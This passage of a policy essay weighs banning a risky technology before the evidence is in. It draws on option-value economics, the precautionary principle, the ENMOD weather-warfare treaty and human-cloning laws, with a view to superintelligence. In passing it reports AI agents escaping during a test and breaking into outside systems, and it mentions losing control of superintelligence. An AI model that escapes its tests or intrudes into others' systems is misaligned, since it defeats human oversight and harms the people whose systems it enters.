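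The argument works only if the ecologists will report whether or not the government builds. Hanemann (1985) calls this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value* and points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. The assumption fits AI badly because much of the evidence comes from training and testing new models, which a ban on development would stop. When the information comes from the risky activity itself, wanting to keep options open can be a reason to do a little of it under controlled conditions. Researchers could still learn a good deal under a ban by studying existing models, though they would learn less about how future models would behave.

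Bans can also be hard to reverse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its account of quasi-option value that a policy's costs may be as irreversible as the damage it is meant to prevent. It gives a fishing fleet as an example of an investment that is hard to convert to another use. A banned field of research would similarly lose its laboratories and trained people, and might not get them back if the ban were repealed. Suppose a ban costs 3 units a year in the starting case, where the limit on its total cost is 21. The ban is worth having if the question is settled and the ban lifted within seven years. If the legislature takes ten years, the ban will have cost 30 units, and it would have been better to wait for the evidence.

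In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the philosopher David Collingridge argued that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. This advice applies to laws as well as technologies.

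Collingridge's problem also casts doubt on the model's assumption that a ban passed after a warning would work as well as one passed today. If lobbying or better algorithms cut the late ban's e from 0.5 to 0.25, the highest collateral cost at which an early ban is still worthwhile rises from 21 to about 34. But if legislators learned enough by waiting to write a ban with an e of 0.7, the figure would fall to about 10.5. The evidence dilemma is largely a dispute over which of these is more realistic. The answer may differ between laws on data centres and laws on algorithms, because inspectors can find data centres but not algorithms.

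### Does the promise of better evidence favour waiting?

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (*Scientific progress and irreversibility*, 2000) found that whether a government should hold off when scientists are about to learn more depends on people's attitudes to risk.

Gollier and colleagues compared two economies that use a product which may prove toxic, with damage that depends on the total used over two periods. Both face the same risk, but in one of them scientists will learn more about the damage before the second period. People there have a reason to use more at first, because they can adjust later. Gollier and colleagues call this "learn then act". But how much they use later will depend on what the scientists find, which makes their future exposure larger from today's point of view. That is a reason to use less at the start, or "act then learn".

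The second effect outweighs the first only if *prudence* is more than twice *risk aversion*. Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles, and prudence, in economics, is the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain. If v is the satisfaction people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is −v‴/v″. In a standard family of formulas for v, these equal γ/x and (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption and γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. Precaution therefore requires γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. At γ = 0.5, prudence is 1.5/x and twice risk aversion is 1/x, so the prospect of better science calls for cutting back early. At γ = 2, they are 3/x and 4/x, so people should use more now and adjust later.

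Economists often assume that γ is 1 or more, so the result supports precaution less than it first appears to. Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as "quite restrictive but plausible". They had in mind harms that build up with exposure, such as those from asbestos or carbon dioxide. Some harms from AI may accumulate like that, but the harm from losing control over superintelligence would be more sudden, and for sudden harms the chance of a timely warning matters more than the shape of v.

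Where harms do come gradually and people learn from use, the best policy may be somewhere between a ban and unrestricted use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry decides when to adopt a productive but risky technology, while society learns how dangerous it is. In this model, the best path is for adoption to start slowly and then speed up. Unregulated companies don't follow that path if other people bear part of the damage. Applying a single rule to every industry helps, but generally doesn't fully correct the problem.

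According to the summary of its published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that faster growth in a technology's productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the damage is large and grows in proportion to that productivity. Faster growth increases both the potential output and the potential damage, so it becomes more valuable to learn about the danger first. This goes against the usual claim that a country must not hesitate when AI is improving quickly. However, the result applies only to adoption, and slower adoption would not have stopped the OpenAI agents, because they escaped during a test.

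Delay also helps only if someone uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of pacing AI, assumes that researchers build up knowledge about safety using the same computing power that advances the frontier. Nobody knows how much an extra unit of research improves safety, so nobody knows how much a month's pause would help. The model distinguishes risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with each step of progress. If the danger lies in the step to superintelligence, a ten-year moratorium only delays the danger by ten years unless researchers make the step safer in the meantime. In the small model, a moratorium without that work would have an e close to zero.

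A rule can limit the risk or fix the date of the next system, and whichever one it doesn't set remains uncertain.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

International law addresses the evidence dilemma in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and went much further. Their statement calls for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. People call both texts the precautionary principle. The Rio version rules out only uncertainty as a reason for delay, so a government could accept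 it and still decide that a particular ban is not cost-effective.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the stronger version "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks just as inaction does. A principle that forbids every risky step would therefore forbid inaction too. He thinks it appears to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. They also consider how bad an outcome would be but not how likely it is, and they neglect the side effects of regulation.

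Kaplan's case against a superintelligence ban illustrates risks on both sides. He writes that an AI that could design a deadly virus might also produce vaccines against it. In the model, those vaccines belong in B.

Sunstein's point about probability matters a great deal when the feared harm is extinction. If H in the starting case rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and p falls from one in ten to one in ten thousand, the ban is worth a collateral cost of about 25, slightly more than before. Anyone who can choose H freely can therefore justify almost any ban, however remote the danger. Large stakes can also count against a ban. If the same technology might avert a catastrophe half as large, B cancels everything the ban would save. When the stakes are this large, the answer depends on numbers that nobody can check, and a legislature should be suspicious of a case for or against a ban that rests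 on them alone.

Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation and that it can make sense to spend heavily against a small chance of disaster. Stewart takes a similar position in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*. He rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle, but wants regulators to consider people's aversion to very large harms and the value of getting more information before they let a risky activity proceed.

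A more direct reply to Sunstein is that the risks on the two sides may not be equally well understood. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a defence of precaution for choices between a familiar option and one with many "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only the known risks will understate the risk of the unfamiliar option. The paper formalises this by adding a weighted residual category for everything the analyst has failed to list. Precaution is right when the weighted loss in that category exceeds the unfamiliar option's advantage everywhere else. The argument depends heavily on the premise that most surprises are unpleasant. AI has produced both unpleasant and welcome surprises, including agents that broke into outside systems and proofs that few mathematicians expected so soon.

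The paper also considers *minimax regret*, a rule for people who can't put a number on p at all. For each choice, they work out how much worse than the best alternative it could turn out to be, then pick the choice for which that shortfall is smallest. In the starting case, a government that bans an impossible capability has a regret of C, while one that waits and gets no warning has a regret of 400 − C. The rule therefore favors a ban whenever C is below 200, almost ten times the limit of 21 that came from setting p at 0.1. The limit is so much higher because the rule ignores probability, and it would be the same for a weapon that almost every physicist considered impossible. The rule suits a government that has no idea what p is, which is not quite the position with AI, where forecasts vary widely but do exist.

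Precaution need not mean a ban. *Precaution and governance of emerging technologies* (2016), which the ethicist Gregory Kaebnick wrote with other members of an American scientific committee, considers gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and might wipe out malarial mosquitoes or damage an ecosystem. The article argues for measures aimed at specific concerns, with "checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades". This avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, because each checkpoint is meant to detect a particular danger. The approach works only if the danger can be detected at a checkpoint, before release.

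Companies are unlikely to take such precautions on their own. Gollier and Treich explain in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (2003) why precautionary policies tend not to emerge in a competitive economy. An AI company that holds back bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should prepare to regulate without yet restricting anyone. They object that precaution may drive developers to countries with less oversight, and that a principle based on uncertainty about the risks gives regulators little guidance on what to restrict. In the model, their proposal amounts to raising d. In the case where C is 30 and waiting is slightly better, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut the expected loss from waiting by about 15, so preparation would be worthwhile if it cost less than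 that. Better monitoring alone would not raise d that far. With an 80% chance of having enough time and an 80% chance of passing the ban, a government that never missed a sign would still have a d of only 0.64.

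## What did the ban on weather warfare achieve?

Governments faced an early version of the evidence dilemma over weather control, because by the early 1970s neither scientists nor the US military had established how well rainmaking worked. The 1977 treaty against using the environment as a weapon is still in force. No weather weapon has appeared, but the treaty may have little to do with that.

### Thirty years of hope

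Many clouds contain droplets that stay liquid well below freezing. In 1946 researchers at the American company General Electric found that dry ice, and then particles of silver iodide, could make such droplets freeze. The ice crystals grow until they are heavy enough to fall, and they reach the ground as snow or rain. This technique, called cloud seeding, cannot create a cloud, so at best it gets more rain or snow out of one that was already close to producing it. That makes it hard to test, because nobody knows how much would have fallen without seeding. Rainfall varies so much that only a long series of randomised trials can separate the effect of seeding from chance.

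Claims about weather modification went far beyond what trials had shown. *Weather Modification and War* (Caplan 1973) collected some of them. The chemist Irving Langmuir speculated in 1947 that seeding could weaken thunderstorms and reduce winter cloud over the northern United States. By 1952 commercial rainmakers were seeding about 300 million acres. In 1963 Lyndon Johnson said that people would one day "eliminate droughts and floods". Caplan, a cloud physicist who opposed the Vietnam War, thought much of the field looked like charlatanism.

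Soldiers also had hopes for weather control. In a 1954 magazine article quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman*, Howard Orville, who chaired President Eisenhower's committee on weather control, suggested that the United States might drench enemy troops or keep rain from enemy crops. Others worried that the Soviet Union would learn to control the weather first. The meteorologist Henry Houghton wrote, "I shudder to think of the consequences of a prior Russian discovery".

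### Rain on the Ho Chi Minh trail

From 1966 to 1972 the US military tested and used cloud seeding in Southeast Asia. The main programme, Operation Popeye, aimed to lengthen the rainy season over the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the south. Planners wanted the extra rain to soften road surfaces, start landslides and wash out river crossings. According to The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, the State Department approved Popeye only provisionally, on condition that it end if it became legally or politically controversial. The Pentagon saw this as an attempt to end the project.

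According to a news report in the Ann Arbor District Library's archive, a defence official later told the Senate that aircraft had flown 2,602 seeding missions from a base in Thailand, beginning in March 1967. Worldview's *Environmental War* (1975) reported that the programme cost $21.6 million between 1967 and 1972, which works out at about $8,300 a mission. The Pentagon estimated that seeding had raised local rainfall by up to 30%.

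That estimate is weak evidence. Worldview describes it as rainfall 30% above average in some instances, which can happen in a wet month without cloud seeding. A fair test would have left a random half of the suitable clouds unseeded, but an army trying to block a road has little reason to do that. In *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a secret summary for the National Security Council in August 1974, Guhin wrote that the programme had apparently affected the primitive roads, but he called its results "certainly limited and unquantifiable".

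The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson disclosed the rainmaking in March 1971. Claiborne Pell, a Democratic senator, spent months asking the Pentagon for information, but the Pentagon told him only that it was classified. In April 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told senators that the United States had never done this "over North Vietnam", which left out Laos. The Pentagon briefed Pell's subcommittee in secret in March 1974. Pell worried more about what might follow rainmaking than about rainmaking itself. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* quotes him asking, "when you open Pandora's box, what comes out with it?"

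### How officials reasoned under doubt

In February 1972 a committee of senior officials advised President Nixon to keep the option of using rainmaking against an enemy if convincing evidence showed that it was essential to national security. If it was only occasionally useful, most members wanted early consideration of a ban, but the Defense Department disagreed. Pollack quotes the advice in *Fulbright Letter*, a State Department memorandum of November 1973. The committee could not apply its own test because it had not seen all the classified evidence, and in May Nixon put off the decision on military use of weather modification.

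In July 1972 the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it later proved feasible, according to a history of the treaty by the Federation of American Scientists. Climate modification meant changing a region's long-term conditions, which nobody could do at the time. The government kept open the option of changing the weather in the short term by rainmaking, which it had already used as a weapon.

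The renunciation made some sense. By 1974 the Pentagon's work on climate modification amounted to one computer research programme, so it had almost nothing to give up. Guhin's summary also warned that a country that changed an enemy's climate might do unforeseen and irreversible harm to its own. In the previous section's model, B and C were tiny, and a small chance of a large H was enough to justify the promise.

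The government had renounced climate modification despite doubts about its feasibility, but officials treated similar doubts about rainmaking as a reason to keep it. That same July, Herman Pollack, who ran the State Department's office for international science, testified against a resolution by Pell calling for a treaty. He argued that the technical status of weather modification was too uncertain and that nobody knew how to verify compliance.

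Sixteen months later Pollack told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that he doubted this position was "any longer credible". The position did not address Pell's reason for wanting a ban, which was that the more dangerous techniques had yet to be developed. It was also hard to reconcile with the government's own finding that physical constraints severely limited the military value of weather modification, since doubts about a weapon of so little value were a reason to give it up.

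### Three options

In 1974 Kissinger ordered a study of possible limits on environmental warfare. The Pentagon's contribution, *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity*, described the state of the art as "minimal" even for fog and rain. The Pentagon's only two operational programmes cleared fog. Guhin's summary added that intensifying or steering storms was mostly theoretical, and that no one had a militarily useful way to alter the oceans or set off earthquakes. Even rainmaking was a "weapon of opportunity", because it needed suitable clouds over the right place when rain would help, and aircraft ready to seed them.

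Guhin set out three options that the agencies had considered.

| Option | What the United States would give up | Main argument for | Main argument against | Who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Nothing | Keeps every option open while officials learn what the techniques are worth | Could start an arms race and discourage scientific cooperation | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Ban on large effects | Climate modification, triggered earthquakes, steered hurricanes, prolonged rainmaking | Removes the most destructive possibilities, and inspectors could detect most violations | Spares the techniques that already exist | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
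| Ban on all clearly hostile use | The above, plus tactical use of rain and fog | Clearer, and easier to negotiate with many countries | Gives up some tactical uses, and small violations might go unnoticed | State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |

The Joint Chiefs could accept the middle option because it would not seriously damage the country's military position. Guhin recommended it as the opening position for talks with the Soviet Union, although he thought the military case for exempting rain and fog modification was not very strong. He also recognized that the United States would appear to be proposing a ban on "everything except the things we know how to do and have done".

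His reason was verification. Observers might notice repeated or large-scale seeding, but would probably miss a few scattered flights. A state could therefore secretly break a ban that covered seeding, the existing weapon, whereas other countries could check compliance with a ban that left it out. Kissinger gave Nixon the same advice on 6 August 1974, in a memorandum with the same title. Nixon resigned three days later, and the talks went ahead under President Ford.

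### How the ban on research fell away

Pell's first resolution, which he and 13 other senators introduced in 1972, would have prohibited research on environmental warfare as well as its use. The Senate passed a later version in July 1973 by 82 votes to 10. According to Guhin, that version still called for a treaty banning any research or experiments directed at such weapons. The Federation of American Scientists quotes only the part about use.

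The idea of limiting research faded in 1974. When Kissinger ordered the interagency study in *International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, he asked for options that included limits on research and development. According to Guhin's summary of the study, however, the agencies did not consider limits on military research. Guhin gave no reason, but other parts of the papers suggest two. The Pentagon insisted that research must continue in case another country took the United States by surprise. The science behind the weapons also came largely from civilian programmes, so a ban on research would have had to distinguish between identical experiments run for different purposes.

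In autumn 1974 the Soviet Union briefly revived the idea, annoying Washington by taking to the United Nations a draft under which states would promise not to develop weather-warfare techniques. The General Assembly voted 126 to none to send the draft on for negotiation, with the United States among five countries abstaining. But in August 1975 the two superpowers submitted identical new drafts that restricted only use. The treaty that followed also restricted only use, so its members may still study, build and test weather weapons.

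### What the treaty prohibits

Most people call the treaty ENMOD, short for environmental modification. Its text appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use...*. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, and it came into force in October 1978. The US Senate consented to ratification by 98 to 0.

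Under Article I, parties to the treaty promise not to harm one another with environmental modification techniques, in war or any other hostile act, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". They also promise not to help anyone else do so. The article does not protect countries that have not joined the treaty.

Article II defines the techniques as any way of changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". It covers living things, rock, water and air. The definition names no technology, so it cannot go out of date as a list of devices would.

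Article III protects peaceful use. States agree to exchange scientific information about it as fully as possible, and they have a right to take part in that exchange. Article IV leaves each government to take whatever measures it considers necessary to prevent violations on its territory.

Under Article V, any party can ask for a committee of experts, which establishes facts but may not vote on matters of substance. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Each of the five permanent members can veto action there, including action against itself.

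The remaining articles are mostly procedural. An amendment binds only the states that accept it. The treaty has no end date. After a first review conference, later ones are held only if enough governments ask for them.

Negotiators agreed on definitions for the three words of the threshold, any one of which is enough to meet it. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means months, or about a season. "Severe" means significant harm or disruption to people's lives, to the economy or natural resources, or to other assets. In *A Sleeping Giant*, a legal study of the treaty, Jarose (2024) traces the threshold to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which wanted to keep the option of using fog and rain tactically.

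Suppose an army seeds clouds over a mountain pass for three days to delay a supply convoy. The rain falls on 40 square kilometres and turns a dirt road to mud. Within a week the road has dried, nobody has died and no crops have been lost. Both countries belong to the treaty, the purpose is hostile, and seeding manipulates a natural process. As Article I is worded, the army has still done nothing illegal, because the rain affected far less than several hundred square kilometres, its effects lasted less than a season, and a late convoy is hardly severe harm.

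Some negotiators would have disagreed. The negotiators had also agreed on a list of effects that they presumed would always pass the threshold, including changes in weather patterns such as precipitation. A Dutch delegate insisted that causing anything on the list was always prohibited. He could think of very little that remained lawful beyond small acts such as making or clearing fog or diverting a creek near a border. The army's lawyers would reply that three wet days do not change a weather pattern.

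A campaign like Popeye would be harder to defend. It went on for years over a large network of roads, so a 30% increase in rain might well have been both widespread and long-lasting. But Jarose notes that a breach requires actual rather than expected damage. A government complaining to the Security Council would have to prove that the seeding had caused the rain. The Senate had already heard that dispute, and the Pentagon could not prove that seeding worked even with its own records.

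### Did it restrain anyone?

By some measures ENMOD has lasted well. It had 43 parties in 1984 and 55 in 1992, and now has 78, including the United States, Russia and China. No party has made a formal complaint under it.

By other measures, governments have almost forgotten the convention. They held review conferences in 1984 and 1992 and none since. When the UN secretary-general asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than the ten required said yes, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use...* (2026). At both conferences, some states tried to clarify or remove the threshold, but states could not reach consensus, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

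The absence of complaints could mean that states obeyed the treaty or that they had no weapon to use. The declassified papers favour the second explanation. The United States had stopped making rain over Southeast Asia by the end of 1972, five years before anyone signed. In 1974 its generals, who wanted no limits, conceded that a ban on large effects would do them no serious damage. Governments had agreed to give up capabilities they did not have, and as far as anyone knows they still lack most of them. An earlier ICRC fact sheet, from 2003, stated that the feared new means of warfare "have not emerged".

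ENMOD could still have prevented a wasteful race. The Soviet Union had a very large civilian programme, and Guhin saw reasonably good evidence of a separate military one, mainly for clearing fog and cloud in the Arctic. Each side could point to the other's work to justify its own. A promise not to use the results made such work less attractive, at least to a government that meant to keep its word. But the treaty left military research lawful and gave nobody a right to inspect it, so it did little to ease the suspicions that might have driven a race. It is difficult to prove that any ban caused restraint, and nobody has identified a project that a government abandoned because of the treaty.

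### A wider reading of the treaty

Most legal scholars have treated ENMOD as a ban on technologies that exist only in science fiction, and one called it a "toothless tiger". Jarose argues that they have misread it and that it also prohibits deliberate environmental destruction by crude, familiar methods.

Scholars based the narrow reading largely on the list of presumed effects, which includes earthquakes, tsunamis and cyclones. But the American delegate explained in 1976 that the drafters had chosen these as examples that would always break the treaty, not to define its limits. He said the treaty covers environmental damage that an army intends, but not damage that is a side effect of ordinary weapons. Negotiators also discussed burning forests and diverting rivers, which need no new science.

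Jarose's best evidence comes from the 1992 review conference, where states agreed that the hostile use of herbicides breaks the treaty if it upsets a region's ecological balance and so causes effects above the treaty's threshold. American aircraft had sprayed herbicides over Vietnam in much the way that farmers dust crops. If herbicides count, she reasons, Article II cannot be limited to futuristic technology. Several countries' military manuals, including the American one, now reflect the 1992 decision.

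On her reading, Russia would probably have broken the treaty if it deliberately destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka dam, because the flood affected about 7,300 square kilometres and both countries are parties to the treaty. China might also have broken it by building military islands on coral reefs, if the construction damaged Vietnam's fisheries.

There are good objections to Jarose's broader reading of the treaty. The preamble refers to saving mankind from "new means of warfare". Only 32 delegations attended the 1992 review conference, and Canada's delegate complained that some of them accepted the ban on herbicides but still regarded the treaty as being about exotic technologies. Jarose thinks that position is absurd. It is certainly inconsistent, but governments are free to agree to inconsistent terms. Her reading still fits the words of Article II better than the narrow one, but it has had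 little practical effect because Russia and China can each veto action in the Security Council.

ENMOD has most clearly influenced military rules on herbicides, an old technology that worked. Its drafters were mostly thinking about hurricanes and earthquakes, but they defined the banned techniques by purpose and effect, so later governments could apply the definition to herbicides.

### Why did money for weather research fall?

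A ban of this kind might have done collateral harm to civilian research. By Caplan's figures, US funding for weather modification rose from $2.4 million in 1960 to $12 million in 1970 and $25.1 million in 1972. Worldview put federal spending on research in the 1974 fiscal year at just under $20 million. By the early 2000s it was below $1 million a year.

The treaty is unlikely to have caused the first part of the fall, because spending had apparently begun to drop by 1974, three years before the signing. However, the two sources may not have counted the same programmes. The treaty's text also gives little support to the idea that it caused the fall, since Article III expressly protects peaceful work and encourages countries to share it.

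Poor results are a better explanation. Caplan recalls that attempts to tame hurricanes, suppress hail and increase rain were "not proven statistically to be successful". Stormfury, the government's project to weaken hurricanes by seeding them, ended in 1983. Its researchers had found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for the method to work, and that unseeded storms went through the same changes as seeded ones. After three decades of promises, these results gave the government a good reason to stop funding the work.

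Popeye itself may have done harm by making civilian scientists look like weapons researchers. Supporters of a treaty argued in the 1970s that all peaceful research would be suspect as long as armies could use the results. If they were right, ENMOD may even have helped the field a little. In the model's terms, ENMOD's C was close to zero, perhaps slightly negative, because it banned only hostile use.

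### State laws against changing the weather

Some American states have done the opposite. Tennessee in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana in 2025, outlawed releasing substances into the air to change the weather, the temperature or the amount of sunlight. In Florida it is a felony, with a fine of up to $100,000. The laws cover cloud seeding and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The parties to the UN biodiversity convention had already urged governments to restrict solar geoengineering in 2010. Some supporters of the state laws were worried about "chemtrails", the trails behind aircraft that they mistakenly believed were chemicals being sprayed deliberately.

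These laws have no threshold and no general exemption for peaceful use. A farmers' cooperative that seeded a few clouds during a drought would break them, although ENMOD provides that the treaty must not hinder such work. The laws are preemptive for solar geoengineering, which no one has tried at a scale that would cool the planet, but they also ban cloud seeding, which Utah and Idaho already pay for to increase their mountain snow. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana probably lose little for now, because most American cloud seeding takes place in the drier West.

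## What happened when human cloning was banned?

Cloning has advanced a great deal, unlike weather control, which has hardly advanced since governments banned its hostile use. Experts once called cloning impossible, and companies now sell it as a service to owners of dogs and polo ponies. Governments passed most of their laws against cloning people between those two stages, in the years after Dolly the sheep was born.

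### How the experts went wrong

Almost all of an animal's DNA is in the nuclei of its cells. In nuclear transfer, a biologist removes the nucleus from an egg and puts in one from another cell. If the egg develops into an animal, that animal is a clone of the one that supplied the nucleus.

James McGrath and Davor Solter tried this in mice in *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development* (1984). When they swapped nuclei between single-cell embryos, more than 90% grew into blastocysts, the hollow balls of cells that implant in the womb. Nuclei from embryos of four or more cells failed. Since nuclei failed after only two cell divisions, using one from an adult seemed hopeless. They concluded in *Science* that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible", as quoted in Philippidis's *“Eureka Moment” Helped Researchers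 Make History 20 Years Ago*. Biologists had never grown an adult frog from another adult's cells either, though about 1% of attempts with tadpole gut cells had succeeded, according to *Nuclear transfer and the development of genetically modified/gene edited livestock*.

The mouse results were sound, but the conclusion went well beyond them. McGrath and Solter had put their nuclei into fertilised eggs. Unfertilised eggs contain much more of a protein complex called MPF, which breaks down the membrane of the incoming nucleus and exposes its DNA to the rest of the egg. *Nuclear transplantation in the mouse* describes later experiments in which even nuclei from eight-cell mouse embryos produced full development, once biologists used suitable unfertilised eggs. *Sheep and Goat Genome Engineering* recounts that Steen Willadsen had cloned lambs this way from embryos of 8 to 16 cells by 1986, two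 years after McGrath and Solter concluded that it was impossible.

In a Dublin bar in 1987, Ian Wilmut of the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh heard about Willadsen's work and changed the direction of his research. His colleague Keith Campbell found that donor cells worked better if he first starved them of nutrients, which stopped them dividing. To make Dolly, the team starved cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe. They removed the chromosomes from unfertilised eggs, placed one udder cell against each egg and fused each pair with a pulse of electricity, which also helped to start the egg dividing. Of the 277 fused eggs, 29 became embryos worth transferring. After about six days, the team moved these into 13 surrogate ewes, and one lamb was born, on 5 July 1996.

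### Laws within weeks

Dolly's birth became public in late February 1997, and on 4 March President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. *Clinton And Cloning* (Palca, 1997) called the order pre-emptive, because no federal project was trying to clone anyone. The government already refused to pay for creating embryos for research. But the *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (Clinton, 1997) explained that existing limits did not explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation and did not bind every agency. Harold Varmus, director of the National Institutes of Health, hoped the order would calm fears of "nightmarish possibilities that are extremely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*.

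The order did not apply to private clinics. Clinton had asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside experts, what to do about them, and it answered in June with *Recommendations of the Commission*. Its members disagreed about whether cloning a child would always be wrong, but they agreed that the method was too dangerous to try on people, and on that basis they supported a temporary federal ban. They wanted the ban to expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to look at the evidence again, and to exempt the cloning of DNA, cells and animals. "Time is an ally in this regard", they wrote, because animal experiments would show whether the danger was falling.

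Clinton (1997) asked for a law along these lines in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*. Under a draft in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council, the ban would have expired after five years. Campaigners at the organisation now called the ETC Group objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all", because it might expire just as commercial cloning became practical. Congress never passed the bill.

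European governments chose a permanent ban. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) says that human cloning "may become a technical possibility", so its drafters knew they were banning it before it was known to be possible. The protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead. It names no technique, and its main ground is human dignity, so a safer technique would not remove the objection.

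The protocol leaves open whether an embryo is a "human being". The Netherlands declared on signing that the term meant only someone who had been born. By November 2025, 24 states had ratified the protocol, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Britain and Germany have never signed it. A state can join only if it also ratifies the parent convention on biomedicine. That convention forbids creating embryos for research, which British law permits.

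### A gap in the British law

British officials believed they already had a ban. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create an embryo outside the body without a licence, and soon after Dolly the licensing authority announced that it would not license anyone to clone a child. The Act also prohibited outright the replacement of the nucleus of an embryo's cell, which was roughly the cloning method McGrath and Solter had tried. But the Roslin team had made Dolly by putting a donor cell into an unfertilised egg, which that prohibition did not cover.

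Bruno Quintavalle, of the Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, thought the licensing rules did not cover cloning either. The Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and a cloned embryo is made without fertilisation. Pattinson and Kind (2017) explain in *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* why opponents of cloning went to court to argue that it was unregulated. If they won, Parliament would have to act, and they hoped it would ban cloning for every purpose.

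On 15 November 2001 a High Court judge agreed with Quintavalle, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001). The government responded with a bill six days later. The Lords dealt with it in one day and the Commons in another, and it became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the judgment, according to the explanatory notes to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001). Anyone who placed in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation could go to prison for ten years. The Act did not forbid cloning an embryo for research, which Quintavalle had wanted to stop.

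The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in Quintavalle's favour in January 2002, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). Lord Steyn reasoned that courts should generally read a statute as "always speaking", applying it to circumstances its drafters could not have foreseen. On that reading, the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along. In 2008 Parliament replaced the emergency law with a general rule about which embryos a doctor may place in a woman.

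The nineteen days are some evidence of how fast a government can act once it has a warning, but they are a best case. Ministers had already promised the law, it had to create only one offence, and no industry wanted to clone children.

### Why agreement on cloned babies was not enough

Congress failed to pass a ban, although almost everyone in it opposed cloning a child. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, published in The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes all human cloning, lists the attempts. In 1998 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ten-year ban on implanting a cloned embryo, with a fine of $1 million, while protecting research. Representative Dave Weldon's bill would have banned making cloned embryos at all. The House passed it by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 a narrower bill, close to Feinstein's, lost in the House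 by 204 to 213.

They were divided over research cloning, in which scientists would make a cloned embryo, let it grow for a few days and take stem cells from it. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's roughly 200 cell types. Cells from an embryo cloned from the patient might replace damaged tissue without the patient's immune system attacking them, and researchers hoped to treat diabetes and Parkinson's disease this way.

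People who regard an embryo as a human life objected that a ban on implantation alone would be worse than no law, because once a cloned embryo existed, the only legal choices would be to freeze it or destroy it. The ethicist Gilbert Meilaender wrote that such laws would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". Opponents also argued that research cloning and reproductive cloning are the same procedure until someone places the embryo in a womb, so each improvement in research cloning brings reproductive cloning closer. They wanted to restrict research cloning for that reason as well as for its own sake.

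Supporters of the research could answer that implantation is a clear line, since it requires a clinic and a woman to carry the pregnancy for nine months. That answers concerns about enforcement, but not the objection that destroying the embryo is itself wrong. Each side therefore preferred no law to the other side's law. The ban on cloned babies was also the popular part of the package, so anyone who agreed to pass it separately gave up the best chance of passing the rest.

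The same thing happened at the United Nations, where France and Germany had proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. By autumn 2003 there were two drafts. Costa Rica's, with 45 sponsors including the United States, sought to ban all human cloning. Belgium's, with 14 sponsors including Britain, China and Japan, would have banned reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to ban, pause or regulate other kinds. According to a United Nations press release, India's delegate said that all states agreed on banning reproductive cloning but not on how to do it. On 6 November the legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question for two years. The votes appear in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

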